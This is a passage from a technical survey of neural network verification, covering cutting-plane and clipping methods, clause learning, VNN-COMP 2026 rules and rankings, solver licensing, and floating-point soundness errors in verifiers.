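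Zhou and colleagues gave BICCOS's cuts to a MILP solver to compare them with Venus2's cuts without the advantage of GPU bounding. The solver was faster than Venus2 on all four benchmarks, although Venus2 also divides each problem into several stronger MILPs.

Integer programmers have known inequalities of this form since at least 1972, when Egon Balas and Robert Jeroslow studied them as canonical cuts. They are also called no-good cuts, because a "no-good" is a combination that cannot lead to a solution. Zhou and colleagues discuss no-good learning as related work and say that BICCOS connects it with cutting planes, but they do not present BICCOS as an adaptation of a particular MILP algorithm.

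### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the input box

Every split restricts the possible inputs and could tighten the pre-activation bounds, but GPU verifiers usually compute those bounds only at the root because recomputing them for each subproblem takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that new backward passes for all the bounds can take ten seconds per subproblem in a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. The paper's method updates the bounds in 0.3 seconds.

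Clip-and-Verify reuses results from the root. A backward pass bounds a neuron's input from below and above with two linear functions of the network's inputs. If the search later fixes the neuron as on, the upper function must be at least zero. This is a linear constraint on the network's inputs, and Clip-and-Verify uses such constraints in two ways.

Relaxed clipping replaces the input box with the smallest box that contains every input satisfying the constraint. In the variant network with two neurons, fixing s as on requires $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$. Neither input can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.5. On the smaller box, d = $x_1 - x_2 - 1.5$ ranges from −2 to −1, so d is off. No unstable neuron remains, and the bound is 0.1. In a larger network, the verifier evaluates all its stored linear functions on the smaller box without a new backward pass.

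A constraint can remove part of the box without narrowing the range of any input. For example, $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ cuts the box [−1, 1]² in half diagonally, but both inputs can still take any value from −1 to 1. Complete clipping uses the constraint directly when it bounds a neuron. For a neuron with input $2x_1 + x_2$, the box alone gives a lower bound of −3. Subtracting $x_1 + x_2$, which applies the constraint with multiplier 1, leaves $x_1$, so the bound rises to −1.

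With one constraint, the bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of the multiplier, and the program finds the best value by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues compared this with Gurobi's dual simplex, limited to ten iterations. A round took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, and both had mean errors below 0.001. Complete clipping is still too slow to apply to every neuron of a large network, so the program uses the BaBSR score to select neurons.

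When a verifier splits the input box instead of ReLUs, the constraint can come from the bound on the output. For the original two-neuron network, the backward pass gave f ≥ 0.5 − $x_1$, so the property holds wherever $x_1$ is below 0.5, and the verifier only has to check the quarter of the box where $x_1 \ge 0.5$. Recomputing the bounds there gives f ≥ 0.1, which proves the property without a split. The input splitting in the first section needed five nodes.

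The largest reductions in branching came from such input splitting. The table gives the total number of subproblems and the total time for three benchmarks: lsnc (stability of neural controllers), ACAS Xu (small networks for aircraft collision avoidance) and nn4sys (networks used in computer systems).

| Method | lsnc | ACAS Xu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 142.3 million; 115 s | 7.2 million; 281 s | 4.4 million; 1,581 s |
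| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million; 99 s | 3.1 million; 151 s | 2.7 million; 1,194 s |
| Relaxed clipping after each split | 66.4 million; 98 s | 2.6 million; 150 s | 2.3 million; 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million; 84 s | 1.5 million; 169 s | 2.1 million; 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks, although the times without clipping seem to come from the 2024 competition, which may have used different hardware.

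Complete clipping was more valuable on very hard problems. On the task of proving the stability of a quadrotor's controller, α,β-CROWN failed to finish in three days without clipping. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger input region, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

With ReLU splitting, clipping also helped both β-CROWN and BICCOS. The table gives the number of instances proved.

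| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

On the two largest benchmarks, clipping alone gained more than BICCOS alone. BICCOS did slightly worse in this rerun than in its own paper, which reported 125 and 140 proved instances, but clipping still compares well with those figures.

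MILP solvers have counterparts to both kinds of clipping. Relaxed clipping is the same calculation as bound tightening on a single row, which solvers use in presolve. Removing the inputs where the output bound is already positive corresponds to reduced-cost tightening, in which a solver narrows a variable's range because values outside it could not improve on the best known solution. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues say that relaxed clipping generalizes a routine from the verifier nnenum, and they do not trace their method to either MILP technique. They credit a reviewer with noticing that complete clipping with one constraint is equivalent to the continuous knapsack problem, a textbook problem that a greedy algorithm solves exactly.

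### Clause learning in NeuralSAT and Marabou

NeuralSAT borrows from SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula over true-or-false variables can be true. Its developers say in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that they based its design on conflict-driven clause learning and on the framework of solvers such as Z3, which combine logic with arithmetic.

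Such a solver treats each unstable neuron as a logical variable. After it fixes some neurons, a separate bounding routine checks whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, the solver identifies decisions that caused the conflict and adds a clause forbidding that combination. In the three-neuron example, the clause could be "s is off or d is off". If a later branch fixes s as on, the clause immediately forces d off.

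The clause forbids the same combination as the cut $z_s + z_d \le 1$. The cut can raise the LP bound before the search has fixed either neuron, while the clause has no effect until one of them is on. Zhou and colleagues make this distinction between BICCOS and SAT-based verifiers and suggest translating learned clauses into cuts as future work.

The available results measure NeuralSAT as a whole, so they do not show how much clause learning contributes. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues list figures from the 2024 competition in which NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each solved 138 ACAS Xu instances, but NeuralSAT took a total of 1,317 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 281.

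Marabou uses a related method called PICID, which Davis and Wu (2026) describe in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*. PICID relies on Farkas' lemma, under which contradictory linear constraints always have some nonnegative multiples that add up to an obvious contradiction. In the example, adding s ≥ 0 and d ≥ 0 gives $2x_1 - 3 \ge 0$, which is impossible for $x_1 \le 1$. This sum doesn't use the condition on t, so PICID can leave t out of the clause from the start. MILP solvers such as SCIP use the same principle to analyse conflicts in infeasible LPs.

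### Lookahead lemmas

BICCOS and clause learning can only use a subproblem after the search has refuted it. Davis and Wu's method, published in July 2026, looks for constraints before the search begins. It fixes each unstable neuron as on and then as off, and runs a quick bounding pass for each case. This can yield three kinds of information:

- If one state is impossible, the neuron must be in the other state everywhere.
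- If fixing one neuron forces another into a particular state, the program records the implication.
- If a third neuron has the range [−1, 2] in one case and [−2, 1] in the other, then [−2, 2] is valid in general. This may be tighter than its bounds at the root.

Lookahead branching could already fix some neurons in this way, but only as a by-product of choosing a split.

The program stores the lemmas as a logical formula. Before bounding a subproblem, it uses a SAT solver to check whether the fixed neurons contradict the formula, and discards the subproblem if they do. It also uses the lemmas to shorten cuts from BICCOS and PICID. Suppose a cut rules out neurons 1 and 3 being on while neuron 2 is off. If neuron 3 is always on when neuron 1 is, the condition on neuron 3 is redundant, and the shorter cut applies in more branches. When the search shows that more neurons have a fixed state everywhere,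 the program can repeat the probing with this information.

Davis and Wu say that SAT techniques inspired each part. Binary implication graphs inspired the implications, simplification during the search inspired the repeated probing, and clause vivification, which removes unnecessary parts of a clause, inspired the shortening of cuts. Probing in MILP solvers is just as close a counterpart, but they credit SAT solving.

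They added the lemmas to Marabou with PICID and to α,β-CROWN with BICCOS. Each cell in the table gives the result without the lemmas, then with them. The last column is the average for the properties proved.

| Verifier and benchmark | Properties proved | Timeouts | Mean subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 / 124 | 40 / 15 | 1,724 / 795 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 / 137 | 122 / 85 | 16 / 13 |
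| Marabou, SafeNLP (language) | 242 / 266 | 238 / 235 | 3,983 / 2,309 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 91 / 92 | 9 / 8 | 2,447 / 1,583 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 88 / 90 | 18 / 16 | 4,434 / 2,713 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 95 / 97 | 35 / 33 | 9,096 / 2,652 |
| α,β-CROWN, Tiny ImageNet | 131 / 135 | 26 / 22 | 1,684 / 1,763 |

Marabou proved 34% more properties on MNIST and 25% more on ACAS Xu. On SafeNLP it proved 24 more properties but found 21 fewer counterexamples, which Davis and Wu attribute to the changed search order. Probing took 19% of the total time on MNIST, mainly because of a few slow problems, and under 3% on the other two benchmarks.

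In α,β-CROWN, the lemmas added only one to four proofs per benchmark. On CNN-B-Adv, the average number of subproblems fell by 71%, but the average time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. α,β-CROWN bounds subproblems in batches on the GPU, so avoiding some of them saves less time than it does in Marabou.

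## The verification competitions and the solver licences their tools still need

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers presenting one of the tools. VNN-COMP, the annual competition that supplied several of the benchmarks above, is a more neutral test. Its organizers run every tool on a common set of problems and publish the results, although many organizers also develop tools that compete.

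### The rules

Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 rules, which closely follow those of the two previous years. Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. The first has 64 virtual CPU cores, 256 GB of memory and no GPU. The second has 32 cores and an Nvidia A10G GPU, and the third has eight cores and an older Nvidia V100 GPU. A team that relied on a MILP solver could therefore choose the machine with 64 cores, compared with the six cores on which De Palma and colleagues had run Gurobi.

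A benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes it also sets the time limits, which should total no more than six hours. ACAS Xu, for example, has 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. The organizers also measure each tool's startup time and adjust the limits to account for it.

A tool earns ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network on it (the next section covers the tolerances). The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

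The competition scores a proof that takes 90 seconds the same as one that takes one second, as long as both finish within the time limit. This puts slow, exact solvers at less of a disadvantage than the mean running times reported in most papers.

Anyone, including the competing teams, can propose a benchmark, and the regular track includes those that get votes from at least half of the participants. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in 2026. Teams have to fix their parameters before the organizers release the final test instances, but they know the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to each one.

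### How the solver-based entrants disappeared

Venus, which uses a MILP solver for the search and adds its own cuts, competed in 2021. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), reviews a dozen complete verifiers and marks those that finished in the top five in 2021 or 2022. The marked verifiers include α,β-CROWN, BaDNB, MN-BaB, ERAN, Marabou and nnenum, but not MIPVerify. MN-BaB could encode a whole problem as a MILP, but this was only one of its modes.

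The problems were also becoming less suited to MILP solvers. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and specifications became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. By 2026, the regular track included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

By 2024, no entrant used a MILP solver as its main engine. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists eight tools, of which Marabou, in third place, probably came closest. Gurobi was an optional accelerator for most of Marabou's work, but on a vision transformer benchmark, Marabou ran one round of bounding and then passed the problem to Gurobi. Marabou did not enter in 2025 or 2026.

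Elena Botoeva, first author on the Venus paper, followed the same path. In 2024, Botoeva was on the team behind NeVer2, which combines bound propagation with its own refinement search and came sixth. In 2026, Botoeva and Max Peeperkorn entered Bright, which came seventh. Bright is a GPU verifier that uses bound propagation and branch and bound, and can send some subproblems to a MILP solver.

Tools that run only on CPUs later fell in the rankings. In 2024, the tools in second to fifth place (PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and NNV) all ran on the machine without a GPU. In 2026, the top eight all ran on a machine with a GPU, although NNV uses it for only one of its methods. The highest-ranked tool on the CPU machine was SuperSimple, in ninth place.

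MILP-based tools have not taken part in recent competitions, so we have no recent results showing how a setup like α-CROWN+MIP, which gives Gurobi tight starting bounds, would rank if it had to solve every benchmark on 64 cores.

### The 2026 results

α,β-CROWN won the regular track, as it had in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the four best tools and two lower-placed ones that are useful for comparison. The regular track has 3,373 instances.

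| Tool | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

The organizers conclude that, as in 2025, the best tools combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound.

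The maximum score was 2,400, and α,β-CROWN earned the full 100 points on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its team had proposed the other three, so its choice of benchmarks does not explain its victory. It lost the most points on vision transformers, where it proved 123 of 200 properties while the tenth-placed tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The α,β-CROWN team had removed most properties with known counterexamples from that benchmark and warns that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its perfect result here is somewhat suspect.

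The order below second place depended partly on the penalty. NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong or invalid answers on safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers, and eight on a benchmark designed to catch unsound verifiers. The penalty reduced its score on both benchmarks to zero. Without the penalty, NeuralSAT's correct answers would have earned it about 140 more points, enough to overtake PyRAT.

Some benchmarks still suit older methods. nnenum runs on a CPU and solves LPs with the free solver GLPK. It settled every instance of two benchmarks, one with networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts and one with a controller for taxiing aircraft. On ACAS Xu, it settled 183 of 186 instances, while α,β-CROWN settled all 186. But it settled only 22 of the 194 instances in nn4sys, whose networks have up to 37 million parameters.

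### How many instances need a search

SuperSimple runs only a projected gradient descent attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, wrote it as a baseline and entered it on the machine without a GPU.

It settled 1,551 instances, or 46% of the regular track. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The search therefore matters mainly for proving true properties, since attacks are enough to refute most false ones.

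The 46% depends heavily on safeNLP, which makes up almost a third of all instances. SuperSimple settled 823 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, mostly by finding counterexamples, and about 32% of the instances on the other benchmarks. Its results on those varied widely, from 149 of 150 instances settled on malbeware, a malware detection benchmark, to 68 counterexamples and no proofs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For these two image datasets, the α,β-CROWN team had filtered out the properties that plain CROWN could prove, which left fewer easy proofs than a random sample of images would contain.

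How well a tool branches and whether it has cuts make no difference on the instances that SuperSimple settles. A MILP-based tool could score the same points on them by running the same attack first. Total scores therefore overstate how much of the competition depends on the search, and the proofs measure this better.

### Where the winner runs out of time

Kaulen also proposed a benchmark at the other extreme, using six image classifiers produced by recent certified training. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (5%) unsolved.

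| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255, wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Because of the timeouts, the first network is only known to be robust on between 66% and 73% of the images and the wide version on between 60% and 75%, so nobody can tell which is more robust. Ladner and colleagues present complete verification as a growing bottleneck for this kind of training, since a more robust network is of little use if its robustness takes too long to prove.

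Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi to verify a certified CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. The network was robust on about half of the images, and verification took 22 seconds per image. Verifiers have become far faster since then, but researchers now train networks that are more accurate and take more work to verify.

For the competition, Kaulen chose ten instances per network: two that α,β-CROWN had solved within ten seconds, two that took it 10 to 100 seconds, three that took it longer and three on which it timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as any other tool, but no proofs. α,β-CROWN came first even though the instances were chosen by its own running times and included 18 it had timed out on, which should have worked against it.

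### What the tools use solvers for

Several of the leading tools still call a MILP solver, although MILP solvers no longer run the whole search. The table covers the 2025 and 2026 entrants whose descriptions include what they use an LP or MILP solver for. A dash means the tool did not enter.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Solver | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Gurobi | MILPs on smaller networks |
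| Vibecheck | – | 2 | Gurobi | MILPs, alongside several other methods |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | Gurobi | LPs |
| Bright | – | 7 | Gurobi | MILPs for some subproblems |
| n2v | – | 8 | HiGHS | LPs, in batches |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | GLPK, optionally Gurobi | LPs |

ACT can also use Gurobi. The descriptions of PyRAT, CORA and NNV do not mention an LP or MILP solver. These tools mainly compute sets that contain every value a layer can output.

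α,β-CROWN needs a Gurobi licence only for certain benchmarks. Its team does not say how many of its proofs came from the solver, so the competition results can't show how much it would lose without one.

The competition reports also contain a table of the external licences each tool requires, but it does not always match the teams' own descriptions. The 2026 table lists no licence for Vibecheck or Bright, although both teams name Gurobi in their hardware and licence entries. The 2024 table has the opposite error, listing a Gurobi licence for Marabou, whose team said it needed none. Counting solver-dependent tools from these tables alone therefore gives the wrong number.

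CPLEX does not appear in the 2025 or 2026 licence tables. GCP-CROWN originally took its cuts from CPLEX, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* still lists GCP-CROWN among α,β-CROWN's methods. The α,β-CROWN team may have stopped using CPLEX in the competition, or the tables may be incomplete here too.

### Do licences shape the tools?

The competition requires each team to submit scripts that install its tool and acquire any licences without human help. A newly rented cloud machine has no Gurobi licence, so the script has to obtain one before the tool can call the solver. A team that uses HiGHS or GLPK can skip this step.

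Commercial software is still common among the top tools despite the requirement. According to their teams, each of the top seven tools in 2026 needs a licence for at least part of its work. Four use Gurobi, two (NNV and CORA) need MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed-source, with a free licence for academic research. The highest-ranked tool that needs no licence is n2v, in eighth place.

n2v is also the clearest case of a team moving away from licensed software. It is a Python successor to NNV from the same group at Vanderbilt University, and it is fully open-source. The team says it wanted to make the tool easier for researchers in verification and deep learning to adopt. But it mentions Python and PyTorch as the means, and the software it left behind was MATLAB rather than a MILP solver. n2v scored 984.5 points and NNV 1149.5, so the rewrite has not yet caught up with the original.

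BICCOS replaces CPLEX's cuts with cuts from the verifier's own search. In a description that Brix and colleagues reproduce, the α,β-CROWN team stresses that BICCOS does not depend on external MIP solvers, but gives scalability to large networks, rather than licensing, as the reason. CPLEX could not solve the first LP on those networks, so a free copy would not have helped.

nnenum moved in the opposite direction. It had used the free solver GLPK, and in 2024 its developers added Gurobi as an option. They kept GLPK as the default, which lets people without a licence run the tool.

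The verifier ny, an early-stage Rust project by alabsystems, is stricter. Its policy forbids third-party LP, MIP, SMT and SAT solvers in the steps that decide a result, and all solving happens in its own engine. The project's description gives no reason for the policy, but it emphasizes proven limits on rounding errors, which are easier to guarantee in code the developers control, so licences may not be the motive.

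The evidence that licences affect research is stronger than the evidence that they affect tool design. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, for example, could not run GCP-CROWN because it had no access to CPLEX. Speed and network size explain well enough why the winning tools moved away from MILP solvers.

### A verifier built in two months

One of the main arguments for using a MILP solver was that someone else had already written it, while a specialized verifier needed its own bounding and branching code. α,β-CROWN builds on a series of papers that began with CROWN in 2018, and its 2026 entry credits five organizations.

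Vibecheck suggests this argument has become weaker. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in about two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. The tool combines bound propagation with adjustable slopes, two ways of representing the possible outputs of a layer, MILP solving, and branch and bound on a GPU. The team thinks the tool's branch and bound may contain new ideas.

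Vibecheck scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN. It settled 3,108 instances in the regular track with no wrong answers, so its fast development did not obviously make it less reliable. The same group's older tool, nnenum, settled 1,378 instances and gave 58 wrong or invalid answers. In the extended track, for benchmarks with fewer votes, Vibecheck was again second, with 574 points to α,β-CROWN's 600.

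Vibecheck's weaker results came mostly on unusual or demanding networks. On binarized networks that recognize traffic signs, it found 22 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 36, and this difference accounts for more than half of the gap in their scores. On an extended-track benchmark involving pairs of collision-avoidance networks, Vibecheck settled 38 of the 50 instances, while α,β-CROWN settled them all.

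Vibecheck also relied on work done before those two months. Bak has worked on verifiers for years and has helped organize the competition since its early editions. The main algorithms were already public, and so was the code of several rival tools. The competition also supplied standard file formats and thousands of test problems, many familiar from earlier years, so the developers could quickly check whether a change had helped. A team with less experience, or one working on a problem without such benchmarks, might need much longer.

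Vibecheck also still uses Gurobi, so it shows that the specialized part of a verifier has become easy to write, but not that an AI agent can easily replace decades of work on a general-purpose solver. SuperSimple supports a similar conclusion without an AI agent. It takes its bound propagation from auto_LiRPA, the open-source library behind α,β-CROWN, and solves almost half of the instances with very little code of its own.

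### Out of the box, the tools complement each other

König tested whether one tool is best for everything, as a ranking can suggest, by running eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. The main experiment used 100 images per network and ε = 0.012. All the tools ran with their default settings, because most users do not have the time or expertise to tune dozens of parameters. The experiments took about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years.

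MIPVerify was not among the eight tools because the software framework König used to run some of them did not support it for this kind of property. The study therefore does not measure how a pure MILP approach compares with them.

For each group of tools, the table gives the number of instances that at least one tool solved, with the number of proofs in brackets. The groups differ between rows because not every tool supports every activation function.

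| Networks | Instances | CPU tools | GPU tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 2,500 | 1,913 (1,744) | 2,308 (2,180) |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 2,500 | 972 (26) | 2,364 (102) |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 600 | 581 (544) | 307 (272) |
| MNIST, tanh | 600 | 556 (527) | 319 (291) |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 600 | 0 | 547 (66) |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 600 | 0 | 497 (3) |

On the MNIST networks with ReLUs, 1,913 instances were solved by at least one of the five CPU tools, but only 42 were solved by all five. The three GPU tools (α,β-CROWN, BaDNB and MN-BaB) overlapped more, but only 948 of the 2,308 instances solved by at least one of them were solved by all three. König concludes that the best tools strongly complement each other and that none consistently dominates. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, also both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that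 the other did not.

On MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, the CPU tools solved nearly twice as many instances as the GPU tools. On CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, the GPU tools solved more than twice as many as the CPU tools, but almost all of their results were counterexamples. Much of that lead may therefore come from better attacks rather than faster bounding.

König also questions how fair it is to compare CPU and GPU tools on one instance at a time, as the competition does when it gives each tool the whole machine for a single instance. A CPU tool can run a separate query on each core, whereas a GPU verifier typically uses the whole GPU for one query. Someone with thousands of properties to check might therefore get more out of a many-core machine than the competition suggests.

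In 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, left fewer instances for other tools to settle. It settled 94% of the regular track, including every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. But its team could tune it for each benchmark, whereas König tested an older version with default settings. A well-tuned α,β-CROWN is therefore the best single choice on the competition's problems, but someone who runs verifiers with default settings may still do better by using several.

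## Numerical errors in solvers and in GPU verifiers

The competition accepts a proof as correct unless somebody produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. Commercial solvers that industry has relied on for decades and GPU verifiers written by a few researchers both calculate in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result. Small rounding errors can lead to wrong answers in both, but in different ways.

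### Tolerances in a MILP solver

Because of rounding, a solver cannot require a solution to satisfy every constraint exactly. By default, Gurobi accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶ (the feasibility tolerance) and binary variables that differ from 0 or 1 by up to 10⁻⁵ (the integrality tolerance). Users can tighten both limits but cannot set them to zero.

The big-M encoding can magnify these errors. Take the two-neuron network from the first section, whose true minimum is 0.5, and suppose that a tool uses M = 100,000 for both −l and u instead of computing bounds. At the input (1, −1), s is 0, so its neuron should output 0. The solver accepts $z_s = 10^{-5}$ as zero, but the constraint on the output then becomes

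$$y_s \le M z_s = 100{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 1.$$

A neuron that is supposedly off can therefore output 1. The other neuron correctly outputs 2, so the solver calculates f = 2.5 − 1 − 2 = −0.5 and reports a violation that does not exist. With the proper bound u = 2, the first neuron could output at most 0.00002, so the tight bounds that made MIPVerify fast also make its answers more reliable.

Running the network on (1, −1) gives 0.5, which reveals the error. The leak cannot cause a false proof by itself, because it only adds solutions and so can only lower the minimum.

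Other solver errors can lead to false proofs. An LP solver stops when its optimality test holds to within a tolerance, 10⁻⁶ by default in Gurobi. After the solver adds multiples of the constraints to the objective, a variable may still have a coefficient of −10⁻⁶, which the solver treats as zero. If that variable ranges from 0 to 100,000, the true lower bound can be 0.1 below the reported one. Rounding can also make a cut invalid. If the exact limit in a constraint is 2 but the solver computes 1.9999999, rounding it down to 1 gives a cut that removes true solutions. Solvers have safeguards against this, but if an invalid cut got through, GCP-CROWN would apply it to every subproblem.

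### Rounding in bound propagation

MILP solvers normally use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. GPU verifiers often use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven, because GPUs process them faster. Each 32-bit operation can introduce a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a program adds up 10,000 numbers one after another, the error can in the worst case reach 0.06% of their combined size. Most of these errors cancel in practice, but a verifier that ignores them can't guarantee that they will. It might report a property as proved because it computed a lower bound of 0.0001, when the true bound is negative. Running the network can't check this result, as it could check a counterexample.

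Developers of the competition entries handle rounding error differently. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can use either 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT's team promises floating-point soundness only on a CPU, meaning that rounding there never makes a bound too optimistic. PyRAT's 2026 entry ran on a machine with a GPU.

### Networks built to mislead verifiers

Researchers first exploited such errors around 2020, mainly against MIPVerify. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs that disproved MIPVerify's robustness results for an already trained network. They also caused CROWN to give wrong results, but had to construct special architectures and weights to do so.

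The difference makes sense, because CROWN's bound usually lies far enough below the true minimum that small rounding errors don't push it above. An exact method has no such margin, and a GPU verifier loses its margin during the search as splitting brings its bounds closer to the true minimum.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) attacked MIPVerify too, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. They exploited floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit numbers, 10²⁰ + 1 − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 1 gives 1. A network with weights of very different sizes can therefore behave differently in the verifier than in use. They used this difference to hide a backdoor, a trigger in the input that makes the network misbehave.

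They stopped this particular attack by changing the weights very slightly, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible. Jia and Rinard called for a more general solution, in which the verifier accounts for rounding in both its own calculations and the network's. These attacks show that verifiers can produce false proofs, but not how often this happens on networks that weren't designed to cause it.

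### Tests with known answers

Most benchmarks can't answer that question either, because nobody knows which of their unsolved properties are true. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, created 225 problems in which the network is robust by construction. One of their nine constructions uses pairs of neurons with the inputs

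$$a_1 = w^\top(x - x_0) + \gamma, \qquad a_2 = -w^\top(x - x_0) + \gamma,$$

where $x_0$ is the centre of the box and γ is positive. The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so the larger one is at least γ. The network takes the larger output of each pair and uses the smallest of these values as the correct label's score. All other labels score zero, so the correct label wins by at least γ everywhere. The problem is still hard for a verifier, because both neurons are unstable if the box is large enough, and a relaxation that treats them separately allows both to output zero. In the tests, γ was as small as 10⁻⁵.

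Another construction uses a big-M MILP to find r*, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It sets ε just below r* so that the property barely holds.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds per problem:

| Verifier | Proved | False violations | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
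| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many of the eight false violations to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers gave such answers when ε was 0.999 times r*.

The ground-truth labels for these barely robust problems are less certain than the paper's title suggests. They come from a MILP solver, and when ε is 0.9999 times r*, an error of slightly more than 0.01% in r* could make the label wrong. For 22 problems with polynomial networks, the label depends on a numerical search that found no violation. The labels for the other 172 problems follow from mathematical arguments. All the tests ran on CPUs, so they do not measure errors specific to GPUs.

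Every property in this set is true, so the set cannot reveal false proofs. To look for them, Troxell and colleagues separately set ε above r* and found a bug in a popular verifier, which they do not name. Before its main search, this verifier used a MILP routine to check the possible violations one by one, but returned only the result of the last check. If the first rival label could win and the last could not, the verifier reported that the network was robust. The error was in the code that interpreted the MILP solver's results, so more precise arithmetic in the solver would not have prevented it. The developers have since fixed the bug.

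*SoundnessBench* (2024) is a benchmark for detecting false proofs. It has 26 networks across nine architectures and 206 problems that each have a hidden counterexample. The networks are trained to have these counterexamples and to make them hard for common attacks to find. The attack that a verifier runs first will therefore probably miss them, so a faulty bound can show up as a false proof. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Huan Zhang, who co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, co-wrote the paper, so the developers found errors in their own tool. However, the networks are fairly small and may not expose errors that build up in large ones.

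*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that every problem in the competition's 2025 version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so a proof probably meant a bug. The 2026 version seems to include true properties as well, since five tools each received credit for 14 proofs. A tool can no longer assume that every property is false.

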